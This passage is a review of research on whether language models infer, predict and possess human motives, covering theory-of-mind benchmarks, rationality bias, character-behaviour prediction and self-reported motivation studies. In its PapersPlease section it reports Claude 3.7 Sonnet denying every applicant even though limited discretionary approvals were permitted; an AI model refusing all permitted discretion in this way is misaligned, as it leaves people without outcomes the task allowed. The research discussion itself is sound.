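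*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Two of the researchers had also worked on MotiveBench. The models took three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, but worse in every pairing on ToMATO, which is based on conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which includes questions about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks, and some with even more levels.

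Some of ToMBench's categories are closely related to motives. The table gives percentage accuracy, first for the model that answers directly and then for the one that reasons.

| Models compared | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 90.9 → 92.3 | 66.1 → 68.9 | 84.7 → 85.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.2 → 90.2 | 68.3 → 66.1 | 83.8 → 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 65.6 → 83.3 | 61.1 → 62.8 | 71.5 → 72.6 |
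| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 84.6 → 87.2 | 68.9 → 65.0 | 82.4 → 81.8 |

Reasoning helped most on questions about beliefs, where a model has to track who saw what. It made little difference on questions about what people want or intend. This suggests that reasoning helps more when an answer follows from facts in the text than when a reader has to judge which of several plausible wishes is strongest. Most MotiveBench questions require that kind of judgement. The Qwen comparisons are the most informative because the same model answers with and without reasoning, whereas o3 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning.

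Gong and colleagues also argue that long reasoning itself causes failure. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were mostly in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

These results may have a simpler explanation. The researchers limited each reply to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Many of the long wrong replies may have reached that limit before the model gave an answer, in which case stopping the reasoning early would help by leaving room for an answer. Harder questions also take longer, so long replies would be wrong more often even if length did no harm. On ToMATO and ToMBench, more reasoning effort made almost no difference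 to the accuracy of o3 and o4-mini, and this finding is more likely than the earlier ones to apply to motives.

Their experiment with answer options is more directly relevant. When they removed the options from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues think that reasoning models search for ways to justify the options instead of working out an answer. GPT-4o's replies about John and the photographer are similar, going through the options one at a time. But removing the options wouldn't work for MotiveBench, because a person could think of dozens of reasons for John to help a musician. A HiToM question has one right answer, such as where a character thinks a vegetable is. When Gong and colleagues had models reason before seeing the options, scores improved on HiToM but not on the two tests with more open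 questions.

Other results favour reasoning. De Haan and colleagues gave the same Claude model 14 altered versions of well-known theory-of-mind problems, with thinking turned on and off. It earned 10 of 14 points with thinking and 7 without. They conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, rather than giving it a new ability. For example, Claude corrected itself about Jake's box. With only 14 items, a few lucky answers could account for much of the difference.

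The same study contains a clear case of overthinking. In one story, a boy opens a kitchen cabinet while cleaning, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts. His father comes in and says that everything is so clean now. With thinking on, Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess. With thinking off, it got full marks on the sarcasm stories. Most people would see the sarcasm at once, and considering other readings only gives a model chances to miss it.

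*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that models that could reason before answering were better overall at tracking what others know, especially when the right move was to keep quiet. But extra descriptive text gave them opportunities to "talk themselves into confusion". MotiveBench questions include irrelevant details by design, so they may bring out this weakness.

### How rational models expect people to be

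Stronger evidence that models overestimate people's rationality comes from gambling. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 choices between pairs of gambles, each of which at least 15 people had made. Models had to predict what a person would choose. The standard rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value:

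expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × its payoff)

A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone maximising expected value would choose it over a certain $5, but many people would take the $5.

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's predictions followed the rule very closely (a correlation of 0.94), much more closely than people's real choices did (0.48). When GPT-4o answered directly, its predictions followed neither the rule (0.28) nor people's choices (0.48) very closely. When it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

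This is the kind of bias that Yong and colleagues suspect, and step-by-step reasoning clearly increased it. But reasoning also raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61, because people do follow the rule to some extent. The average squared error, however, got worse with reasoning for three of the four models tested both ways, partly because their predictions became all-or-nothing, while people usually split between the two gambles. So a model can be too rational and still predict people better than one that hardly uses the probabilities.

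The researchers then reversed the task. They showed models which of several bundles of sweets someone had chosen, and asked how strongly each of 47 such choices suggested a liking for one particular sweet. This is closer to a MotiveBench motive question, because the model has to infer what a person wants from what they did. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated with people's at 0.97 when it reasoned step by step and 0.65 when it answered directly. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the figures were 0.87 and 0.51. Reasoning brought the model's inferences closer to people's because people also assume that others choose rationally.

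That makes it harder to tell whether models are over-rational on MotiveBench. Its answer key records what readers think a character wants or will do, not what anyone did. If readers assume that people are rational, a model with the same assumption should agree with them. People may also assume this when they predict behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk than they were themselves. But they didn't compare the models' predictions with human ones, so their results show that models are too rational compared with what people do, and don't show whether they are also too rational compared with what people expect. GPT-4o would lose points on MotiveBench for over-rationality only if its answers were more rational than readers expect.

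The difference between the two tasks fits the chain-of-thought scores, where the stronger models lost accuracy on predicting acts but kept nearly all of it on explaining them. This is suggestive, but choosing between gambles has little in common with deciding whether to write a ballad, for which nobody can calculate an expected value.

Models' own choices don't all become more rational as models improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a large set of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, and often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The experiments tested the models' own decisions, not their predictions about others, but the results suggest that models may be too rational in only some kinds of judgement.

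### Whether models expect people to be too good

The evidence on idealism comes mostly from simulated conversation. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models play groups of people in chatrooms and compared their conversations with those of crowdworkers. The simulated people were more positive, repeated one another more, and used fewer words of disagreement. The tone became even more positive in larger groups, which were tested with one small Llama model. The models also gave their characters unusually good jobs. Between 27% and 62% of the characters were professionals, compared with about 10% of the world's workforce.

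The researchers found a likely source for the cheerful tone. In two datasets that developers use to train models on human preferences, the responses people preferred were more positive than those they rejected. A model trained on such data would learn to sound pleasant. This makes the finding less relevant to MotiveBench, because a model can write agreeable dialogue without assuming that people are good, and may still identify why a character lies. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing conduct. It found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people are, and that a society of models was more uniform than a human one. But these results also concern the models' own choices rather than their explanations of human motives.

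Bian and colleagues found that the conversations of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than those of the other six models. o3's tone didn't differ significantly from that of people in one of the two sets of human conversations. The researchers suggest that structured reasoning may counteract the tendency to please. The models differ in other ways too, so the cause could lie elsewhere in their training, but the result doesn't support the idea that step-by-step reasoning makes models more idealistic.

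Models also seem to lack the wishful thinking common in people, who tend to overestimate the chance of things they hope for. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) tested for it in scenarios about probability games, natural disasters and sport. In the first experiment, only two models showed it, and only when they played characters in the sports scenarios. In logical problems, models showed it only after the researchers told them to be hopeful. This is evidence against a general optimism in models, but it supports the claim that they are more rational than people by default. A model that reasons from the actual odds could therefore fail to predict the behaviour of someone who overestimates their chance of success.

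None of these studies compares models with both what people expect and what people do in everyday situations. Blogs could allow this comparison because later entries sometimes record what the writer did next. Researchers could stop a blogger's story at a decision, ask models and readers to predict the outcome, and check both predictions against the later entry. A model that picked the charity concert when the singer had written a ballad would be too idealistic about what people do. If readers made the same mistake, MotiveBench's answer key would contain it too.

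## Inferring a motive, acting on it and having one

Yong and colleagues ask whether language models can understand and exhibit human-like motivation. That question covers at least four abilities, each of which calls for different tests. Suppose the accountant who stays late to finish a budget is afraid of losing her job.

- A model can name her motive, by working out from her behaviour that she is worried about layoffs. MotiveBench's motive questions test this ability, and so do all the questions in MultivationBench.
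- It can predict what she will do next, such as updating her CV, or play her part in a simulation. MotiveBench's behaviour and joint questions test this for a single step, and two other benchmarks use longer histories.
- It can weigh her need for security against a colleague's wish for promotion when only one of them can have what they want. *PapersPlease* tests decisions of this kind.
- It can have a motive of its own, and prepare the budget well or badly because of something it wants. Several studies from 2026 look for signs of this.

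Being good at inferring motives doesn't guarantee being good at acting on them, or having motives of one's own. A skilled fraudster can read people's motives very well and still disregard their needs. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their models only observe completed stories, and don't have to act or predict how a motive would change if events went differently. Their results therefore show very little beyond how well the models name motives.

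### Explaining an act and predicting the next one

MotiveBench allows a direct comparison between naming a motive and predicting behaviour. The table shows per-question percentage accuracy for the two strongest models tested. The last column shows how many of the 29 models did better on joint questions than on behaviour questions.

| Source | GPT-4o: motive / behaviour / joint | Qwen2.5-72B: motive / behaviour / joint | Models better on joint than behaviour |
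|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Hub | 93.8 / 91.3 / 90.1 | 95.4 / 90.1 / 89.7 | 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 96.7 / 95.6 / 98.8 | 96.1 / 93.4 / 95.6 | 26 |
| Blogs | 93.9 / 88.8 / 92.6 | 94.9 / 84.7 / 90.1 | 26 |

Both models do worse on behaviour questions than on motive questions in all three sources. Overall, the gap is 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. With 200 questions of each type, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, so GPT-4o's could easily be due to chance in which questions were included. Most of the other models show the same pattern, including all 29 on Persona-Hub. But because they all answered the same questions, this mainly confirms that these particular behaviour questions are harder.

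Predicting an action from a motive may be harder than inferring a motive from an action, because an act that has already happened limits the motives that could explain it, while someone with a given motive can usually act on it in several ways. Dr Carter could respond to the offer from abroad by proposing a compromise, which is the consensus answer, or by putting off the decision for a few months. People may also find these questions harder. Yong and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed on each question type, so the models' lower scores could partly reflect less certain consensus answers.

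Yong and colleagues expected joint questions to be the hardest. This was true for Persona-Hub, but on the other two sources most models did better on joint questions than on behaviour questions. On the Amazon scenarios, GPT-4o did better on joint questions than on any other type.

The format may help models, because each joint option pairs an act with a motive and a model can reject an option if either one doesn't fit. In the question about the country singer, one wrong option has her appear on a cooking show with a famous chef in pursuit of fame. The show would be a natural next step, since she has been cooking with barbecue chefs, but the motive doesn't suit her. The question also hints at her motive, although the instructions for joint questions ruled out direct clues. A model answering it therefore has roughly the information a behaviour question would give it, plus a motive attached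 to every option.

But this can't be the whole explanation, since Persona-Hub's joint questions have the same format and are harder. The choice of questions probably matters more. Each question has its own text, and the Amazon and blog sets contain only 50 of each type. In the blog set, GPT-4o answered only about two more joint questions correctly than behaviour questions, so a few difficult behaviour questions would be enough to reverse the expected order. The published table may also contain copying errors, since Llama 2-70B and Qwen2.5-7B have identical scores on all three types of blog question, but one or two wrong rows wouldn't change the pattern. A fairer comparison would use the same text and the same six acts every time, and vary only whether the model is told the motive.

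That experiment would also test whether a model can infer an unstated motive and then use it to choose between options that describe only acts. MotiveBench never requires this, though predicting people in everyday life usually does.

*SimpleToM* (2024) tests a similar step for knowledge instead of motives. Its short stories involve a character who is unaware of something, and avoid words such as "sees" and "believes". For example, a shopper might pick up a carton of milk that has gone off. Models answer one question about whether the shopper is likely to know about the milk, and another about which of two things the shopper will do next. According to a summary by Saxena and colleagues, leading models got over 95% of the awareness questions right but under 50% of the behaviour questions, which is worse than guessing. The models must often have predicted that characters would act on information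 they didn't have.

*SimpleToM* concludes that inferring a mental state and applying it are separate abilities in language models. The results date from 2024, and newer models may have closed much of the gap between the two abilities. They also concern what people know rather than what they want. Still, they are a good reason not to infer from MotiveBench's small gap that models can use a motive they have had to work out themselves.

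### Predicting a character's conduct over time

Predicting a single next step is also a limited test. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces BehaviorChain, a benchmark built from novels and biographies. It follows 1,001 characters through 15,846 acts, or about 16 each. The model receives a profile of the character, a summary of earlier chapters, and everything that has happened in the chain so far. It then chooses the character's next act from four options.

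One chain follows Jay Gatsby, whose profile says his goal is to reunite with his former lover, Daisy. On a very hot day, Daisy asks who wants to go to town. In the correct answer, Gatsby stares at her. In the others, he wonders whether the trip is practical, jumps up and urges everyone to leave at once, or shrugs and looks out of the window. The stare is correct because Fitzgerald wrote it, though a man in love might well jump up. In MotiveBench, the correct answer is instead the one most annotators expected.

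Llama 3.1-70B did best of the ten main models, with 57.4% of acts right, and GPT-4o got 55.9%. Guessing gives about 25%. Li and colleagues also measure how well a model keeps going without a mistake. Their formula is ambiguous, but their published baselines fit this version:

chain score = (unbroken stretches in which every choice is right) ÷ (all unbroken stretches in the chain)

A chain of three acts has six such stretches: three of one act, two of two acts and one of three. A model that gets only the first two acts right gets three of the six stretches entirely right, so it scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.158. If its mistakes had been spread at random over chains of 16 acts, it would have scored about 0.14. Its correct answers therefore cluster only slightly, and its chain score is low mostly because it got 44% of single acts wrong.

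In these tests, the history always contains what the character did in the novel, so a model's mistakes don't carry over to later questions. When Li and colleagues put the model's own choices into the history instead, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 42.0%. They call this a snowball effect, in which early errors lead to later ones. It is a problem for simulating a person, because there is no book from which to correct the history. But the measured drop may overstate the problem. The context for each new question still follows the novel, so it can contradict the history after a mistake, whereas in a real simulation the world would respond to what the character had done.

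Some of the scores may also reflect memory. Models did better on characters from older books, which are more likely to be in their training data, and on acts important enough to appear in published chapter summaries. There is no human score for comparison, and readers who don't know *The Great Gatsby* might also fail to predict the stare, so 57% doesn't show how far models are from people.

In a second version of the task, models wrote the next act themselves and a version of GPT-4o judged whether it suited the character. GPT-4o scored highest, at 47.1%. GPT-3.5, which had been close to chance on multiple choice, scored 32.0%, ahead of Llama 3.1-70B at 27.4%. GPT-3.5 probably doesn't understand characters better than Llama 3.1-70B. The judge may have favoured the style of OpenAI's models, a risk that Li and colleagues acknowledge in more general terms.

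*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memorised novels by using invented characters, and it also tested people. Of its 11 characters, one is high and one is low on each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and one is in the middle on all five. A language model wrote 1,000 autobiographical memories for each character. All the characters face the same 64 situations, and experts settled how each character would respond.

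The wrong options in a question are other characters' responses to the same situation, so every option could be a sensible response. In one question, all four options involve filing the same complaint about an injustice in the community. The target character is very introverted, and the correct option is to prepare in advance, act alone and keep the complaint short. Other options involve recruiting allies, moralising or assigning blame. The model receives the character's occupation and up to a few dozen relevant memories, but not the personality profile.

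Without the memories, the 16 models tested were close to chance. With them, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 64.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 52% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 42%. On a sample of 150 questions, four psychology students averaged 80.8%, compared with 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The students received the same memories as the models, so this is fairly good evidence that recent models are still behind people at this task. The students had one advantage, because they answered the questions in sequence and could compare options across questions.

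Giving Gemini 3.8 Flash the hidden profile as well as the memories raised its score from 64.9% to 77.7% on the full set. That gain is about three quarters of the gap between the model and the students, so much of its difficulty seems to be in working out who the character is. In *SimpleToM*, by contrast, models inferred the mental state easily but failed to apply it. The results may differ because recognising an introvert from scattered memories means combining dozens of facts, whereas noticing that a shopper can't see inside a carton takes only one.

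Some characters were much harder than others. Averaged over all the models and methods of retrieving memories, accuracy was 57.9% for the very conscientious character and 28.1%, barely above chance, for the one with very low conscientiousness. Models may tend to predict responsible behaviour whoever the character is, which would fit Yong and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-4o is too idealistic about people. However, the character low in openness was almost as hard, at 28.3%, so this tendency is probably not the only cause. A simple check for it would be to count how often models wrongly chose the conscientious character's response.

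### Weighing one person's need against another's

*PapersPlease*, named after a video game, asks the model to play an immigration inspector in a fictional country that has just reopened its borders after a war. Every applicant has incomplete documents. The inspector may use personal moral judgement to admit "a very limited number" of them, but could face severe consequences if caught. GPT-4o mini wrote the 300 basic pleas, 100 for each of Alderfer's classes, from handwritten examples, and the researchers reviewed them. In one existence plea, the applicant is fleeing drought and hunger. In a relatedness plea, the applicant hopes to find the mentor who took them in after they lost their family. In a growth plea, the applicant is a programmer invited to present at a technology summit.

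Each model judged the 300 pleas one at a time. The table shows how many it approved out of 100.

| Model | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 47 | 74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89 | 53 | 63 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 83 | 11 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five models that admitted anyone denied relatedness pleas most often, and four of them also approved those pleas least. The exception was Llama 3.1-8B, whose approvals ran in the reverse of Alderfer's order, with existence last, because it gave no usable decision on 13 of the existence pleas. It denied 4 existence pleas, 7 relatedness pleas and 3 growth pleas, but these differences are too small to mean much.

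Approval measures priority, so this result may be unrelated to the models' low scores on love and belonging in MotiveBench. A model can correctly identify why someone misses an old mentor and still rank hunger as more urgent, as a human inspector might. To find out whether misunderstanding plays any part, researchers could first ask each model what the applicant needs and how badly, and then ask for a decision.

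The pleas differ in more than the type of need. The programmer offers something to the host country, and the prompt tells inspectors to consider political as well as moral factors. The person looking for a mentor offers nothing comparable and isn't in immediate danger. These differences could explain why models preferred growth to relatedness, even if they don't generally rank careers above relationships. Pleas matched for urgency and for benefit to the country would be a better test.

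Another difficulty is that each model was allowed very few exceptions but judged every plea separately, so it could not know how many exceptions it had already made. GPT-4o mini admitted 99 of the 100 existence applicants. No inspector following the instructions would do that, though approving any one of them may have been reasonable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused everyone, perhaps because it gave more weight to the rule about documents.

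A second experiment gave the models one plea of each class and told them to approve one applicant and deny the other two. Over 100 such trios, the models split into two groups. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-14B mostly chose the existence applicant, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Llama models spread their choices more evenly over the three classes. Each model differed significantly from every model in the other group and from none in its own.

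Claude had a clear priority once it had to admit someone, so its refusals in the first experiment didn't come from indifference between needs. Llama-4-Maverick approved 83 existence pleas and 11 relatedness pleas when it judged them one at a time, but its choices were much more balanced when the pleas competed. A model's ranking of needs evidently depends on how the decision is set up, so neither experiment reveals a fixed set of values.

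*PapersPlease* describes models that put existence needs first as closer to human expectations. That description relies on Alderfer's theory, because nobody asked people to judge the pleas. The theory is about what people want for themselves, not whose request an official should grant. Someone could care most about their own relationships and still admit a hungry stranger first. The paper calls for a study of human priorities. Until there is one, the results show how the six models differ, but not which is most like a person.

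Decisions also changed when the researchers repeated the test with a line added to each plea giving the applicant's gender, race or religion. GPT-4o mini became more willing to approve relatedness and growth pleas for most identities, so merely including such a line seems to have made a difference. Llama-4-Maverick approved fewer applicants for most identities, with the largest falls for Black, Asian and Hindu applicants. Because these decisions changed while the need stayed the same, a model's approvals can't be a pure measure of how much it values that need.

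### Tasks that people and GPT-4o set themselves

All the tests so far are about other people's motives. One way to look for a model's own motives is to give it free time. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people to imagine being in a real room containing a few listed ordinary objects, and to invent at least three tasks to pass the time. Some lists also included another person. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their values and ways of thinking. GPT-4o did the same exercise twice, once with only the instructions and once with a participant's questionnaire profile as well.

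People's tasks followed their values to some extent. Those who valued openness to change over tradition and security invented tasks that other people judged more novel and more fun, though both effects were small. Self-interest, the other value the researchers tested, had no such relationship.

GPT-4o's tasks were quite different from people's. When another person was in the room, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's without a profile and 24% with a profile. Relaxing and household activities made up 32% of people's tasks and at most 5% of the model's. With a profile, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic. Raters found these tasks more mentally demanding and less physical than people's, but more novel and slightly more fun.

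Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks the value-driven motivation that people have, and that describing values in a prompt doesn't supply it. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that the tasks GPT-4o suggests are on average less social and less physical than people's. A model could suggest too much music on average, for example, and still respond correctly to every difference between profiles. To show that the tasks don't follow values, one would have to check whether profiles high in openness led to more novel tasks, as they did for people. Lu and colleagues report this analysis for the human tasks but not for GPT-4o's.

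The comparison of fun and novelty has another weakness. Raters saw all 575 tasks that people invented, but only the first task GPT-4o produced for each profile. If people's first ideas are better than their third, the comparison favours the model.

It is also unclear which ability the experiment measures. When GPT-4o receives a participant's profile, it has to predict what someone with those values would do. Only the version without a profile comes close to asking what the model itself would choose, and even then GPT-4o had to imagine a human situation, with a body and time to fill. Making music with a kalimba, a small thumb piano, featured in 13% of its tasks and 1% of people's. This could be a preference of some kind, or only a tendency to associate the objects in the room with certain words. Either way, the results are better evidence that GPT-4o is unlike people than that it has no motives.

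### Whether reported motivation predicts behaviour

A more direct method is to ask models how motivated they are and check whether the answers predict anything. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five models over 1,300 tasks, including coding, creative writing and counting from one to a billion. The models rated their motivation from 0 to 100 before each task.

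Models gave similar ratings when asked twice (an average correlation of 0.88). The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings, and coding tended to score high and repetitive work low. The ratings also predicted what models chose in separate sessions when they had to pick one of two tasks to carry out. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other one.

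The link between motivation and choice was reliable but not always strong. If the published coefficients are per point of motivation, a 10-point lead raised the chance of choosing a task from 50% to about 54% in the model with the weakest link. The researchers also stopped each model after it had chosen, so a model that chose an unpleasant task never had to do it.

To measure effort and performance, Nahum and colleagues had the models carry out tasks in separate sessions, and another language model graded the results. Ratings made beforehand correlated at 0.33 with overall performance, 0.31 with effort and 0.18 with answer length. The correlations with performance are similar to those found in people, but motivation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in performance. Ratings made afterwards correlated more strongly, at 0.41 with performance and 0.44 with effort. But the model could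 see its finished answer by then, so it may simply have been judging its own work.

Ability could explain much of the relationship. Some of the tasks were physically impossible for a language model or were likely to make it refuse. A model that can identify the tasks it does well would rate them highly, choose them more often and perform better on them, without wanting anything. Nahum and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this explanation. When models rated aspects of each task, the ratings formed two groups, one for interest, challenge and value and the other for mastery and fear. Both groups predicted overall motivation. Comparing tasks that a model performs equally well would help to distinguish motivation from ability.

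The researchers also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence to the task. Promises of money, threats and encouragement all raised the ratings, but improved the work of only some models. Statements that the effort was futile or meaningless lowered the ratings and made the work worse. Since the tasks stayed the same, this shows that the wording caused the change. But the futility prompt included the statement that there was no point in trying hard, and a model that tries less after reading this may only be following what it takes to be an instruction.

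Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to isolating a motive. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives or adopting different policies. The choices were very consistent, and rankings based on them predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would bring about an outcome from near the top or bottom of the ranking of the model that wrote it. Three other models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake.

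The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model prefers, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

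Models did not write better when the prize was an outcome they had said they preferred. Telling them to try harder clearly improved their writing, so they had room to do better. A harmful prize made their writing worse, so the prize had some effect. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence of preferences that motivate a model in other situations.

This experiment is more informative about motives than the correlations with self-reports, because both entries in a pair involve the same task, so ability can't explain a difference between them. But the studies measured different things, since Nahum and colleagues asked about liking for a task, while Zhou and Ackerman varied what would happen afterwards. A person can enjoy writing essays and still write no better for a good cause. The effect of harmful outcomes is an exception to the general result.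 Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which may have given them something like an aversion that affects their work even when nobody mentions effort.

*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. The recipient may affect persistence and quality differently, so a model that works longer for a favoured charity won't necessarily write better sentences for it.

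Nahum and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had motivation, not that the models feel anything or that motivation exists as a state inside them. On this reading, "motivation" summarises several regularities in behaviour. If a user can predict from a model's rating which task the model will choose and roughly how well it will do, the rating is useful whatever produces it.

The other reading is that models imitate what people write about their work. People often complain about repetitive jobs and describe creative ones as fun, and the models explained their ratings in much the same words. Nahum and colleagues also had 162 people estimate how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the estimates for humans and 0.39 with those for AI. People thought humans would be keen to volunteer at an animal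 shelter and an AI wouldn't be, but the models reported high motivation. A language model can't volunteer at a shelter, so this rating seems to reflect what people say rather than what the model is inclined to do.

The two readings are largely compatible. Imitation can affect conduct as well as words, since a model that has learned how bored people write may produce careless work when it describes a task as boring. Its rating would then predict its behaviour, as Nahum and colleagues found. The readings differ over unfamiliar situations where the same preference is at stake. A motive in the ordinary sense should still affect behaviour there, as the accountant's fear of losing her job would affect more than her budgets. Zhou and Ackerman looked for such effects and mostly didn't find them. For now, self-reports seem useful for predicting which tasks a model will choose, but they are weak evidence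 that it wants anything. Running the donation task and the writing competition with the same models and the same outcomes would show whether the models' preferences affect persistence, quality or neither.
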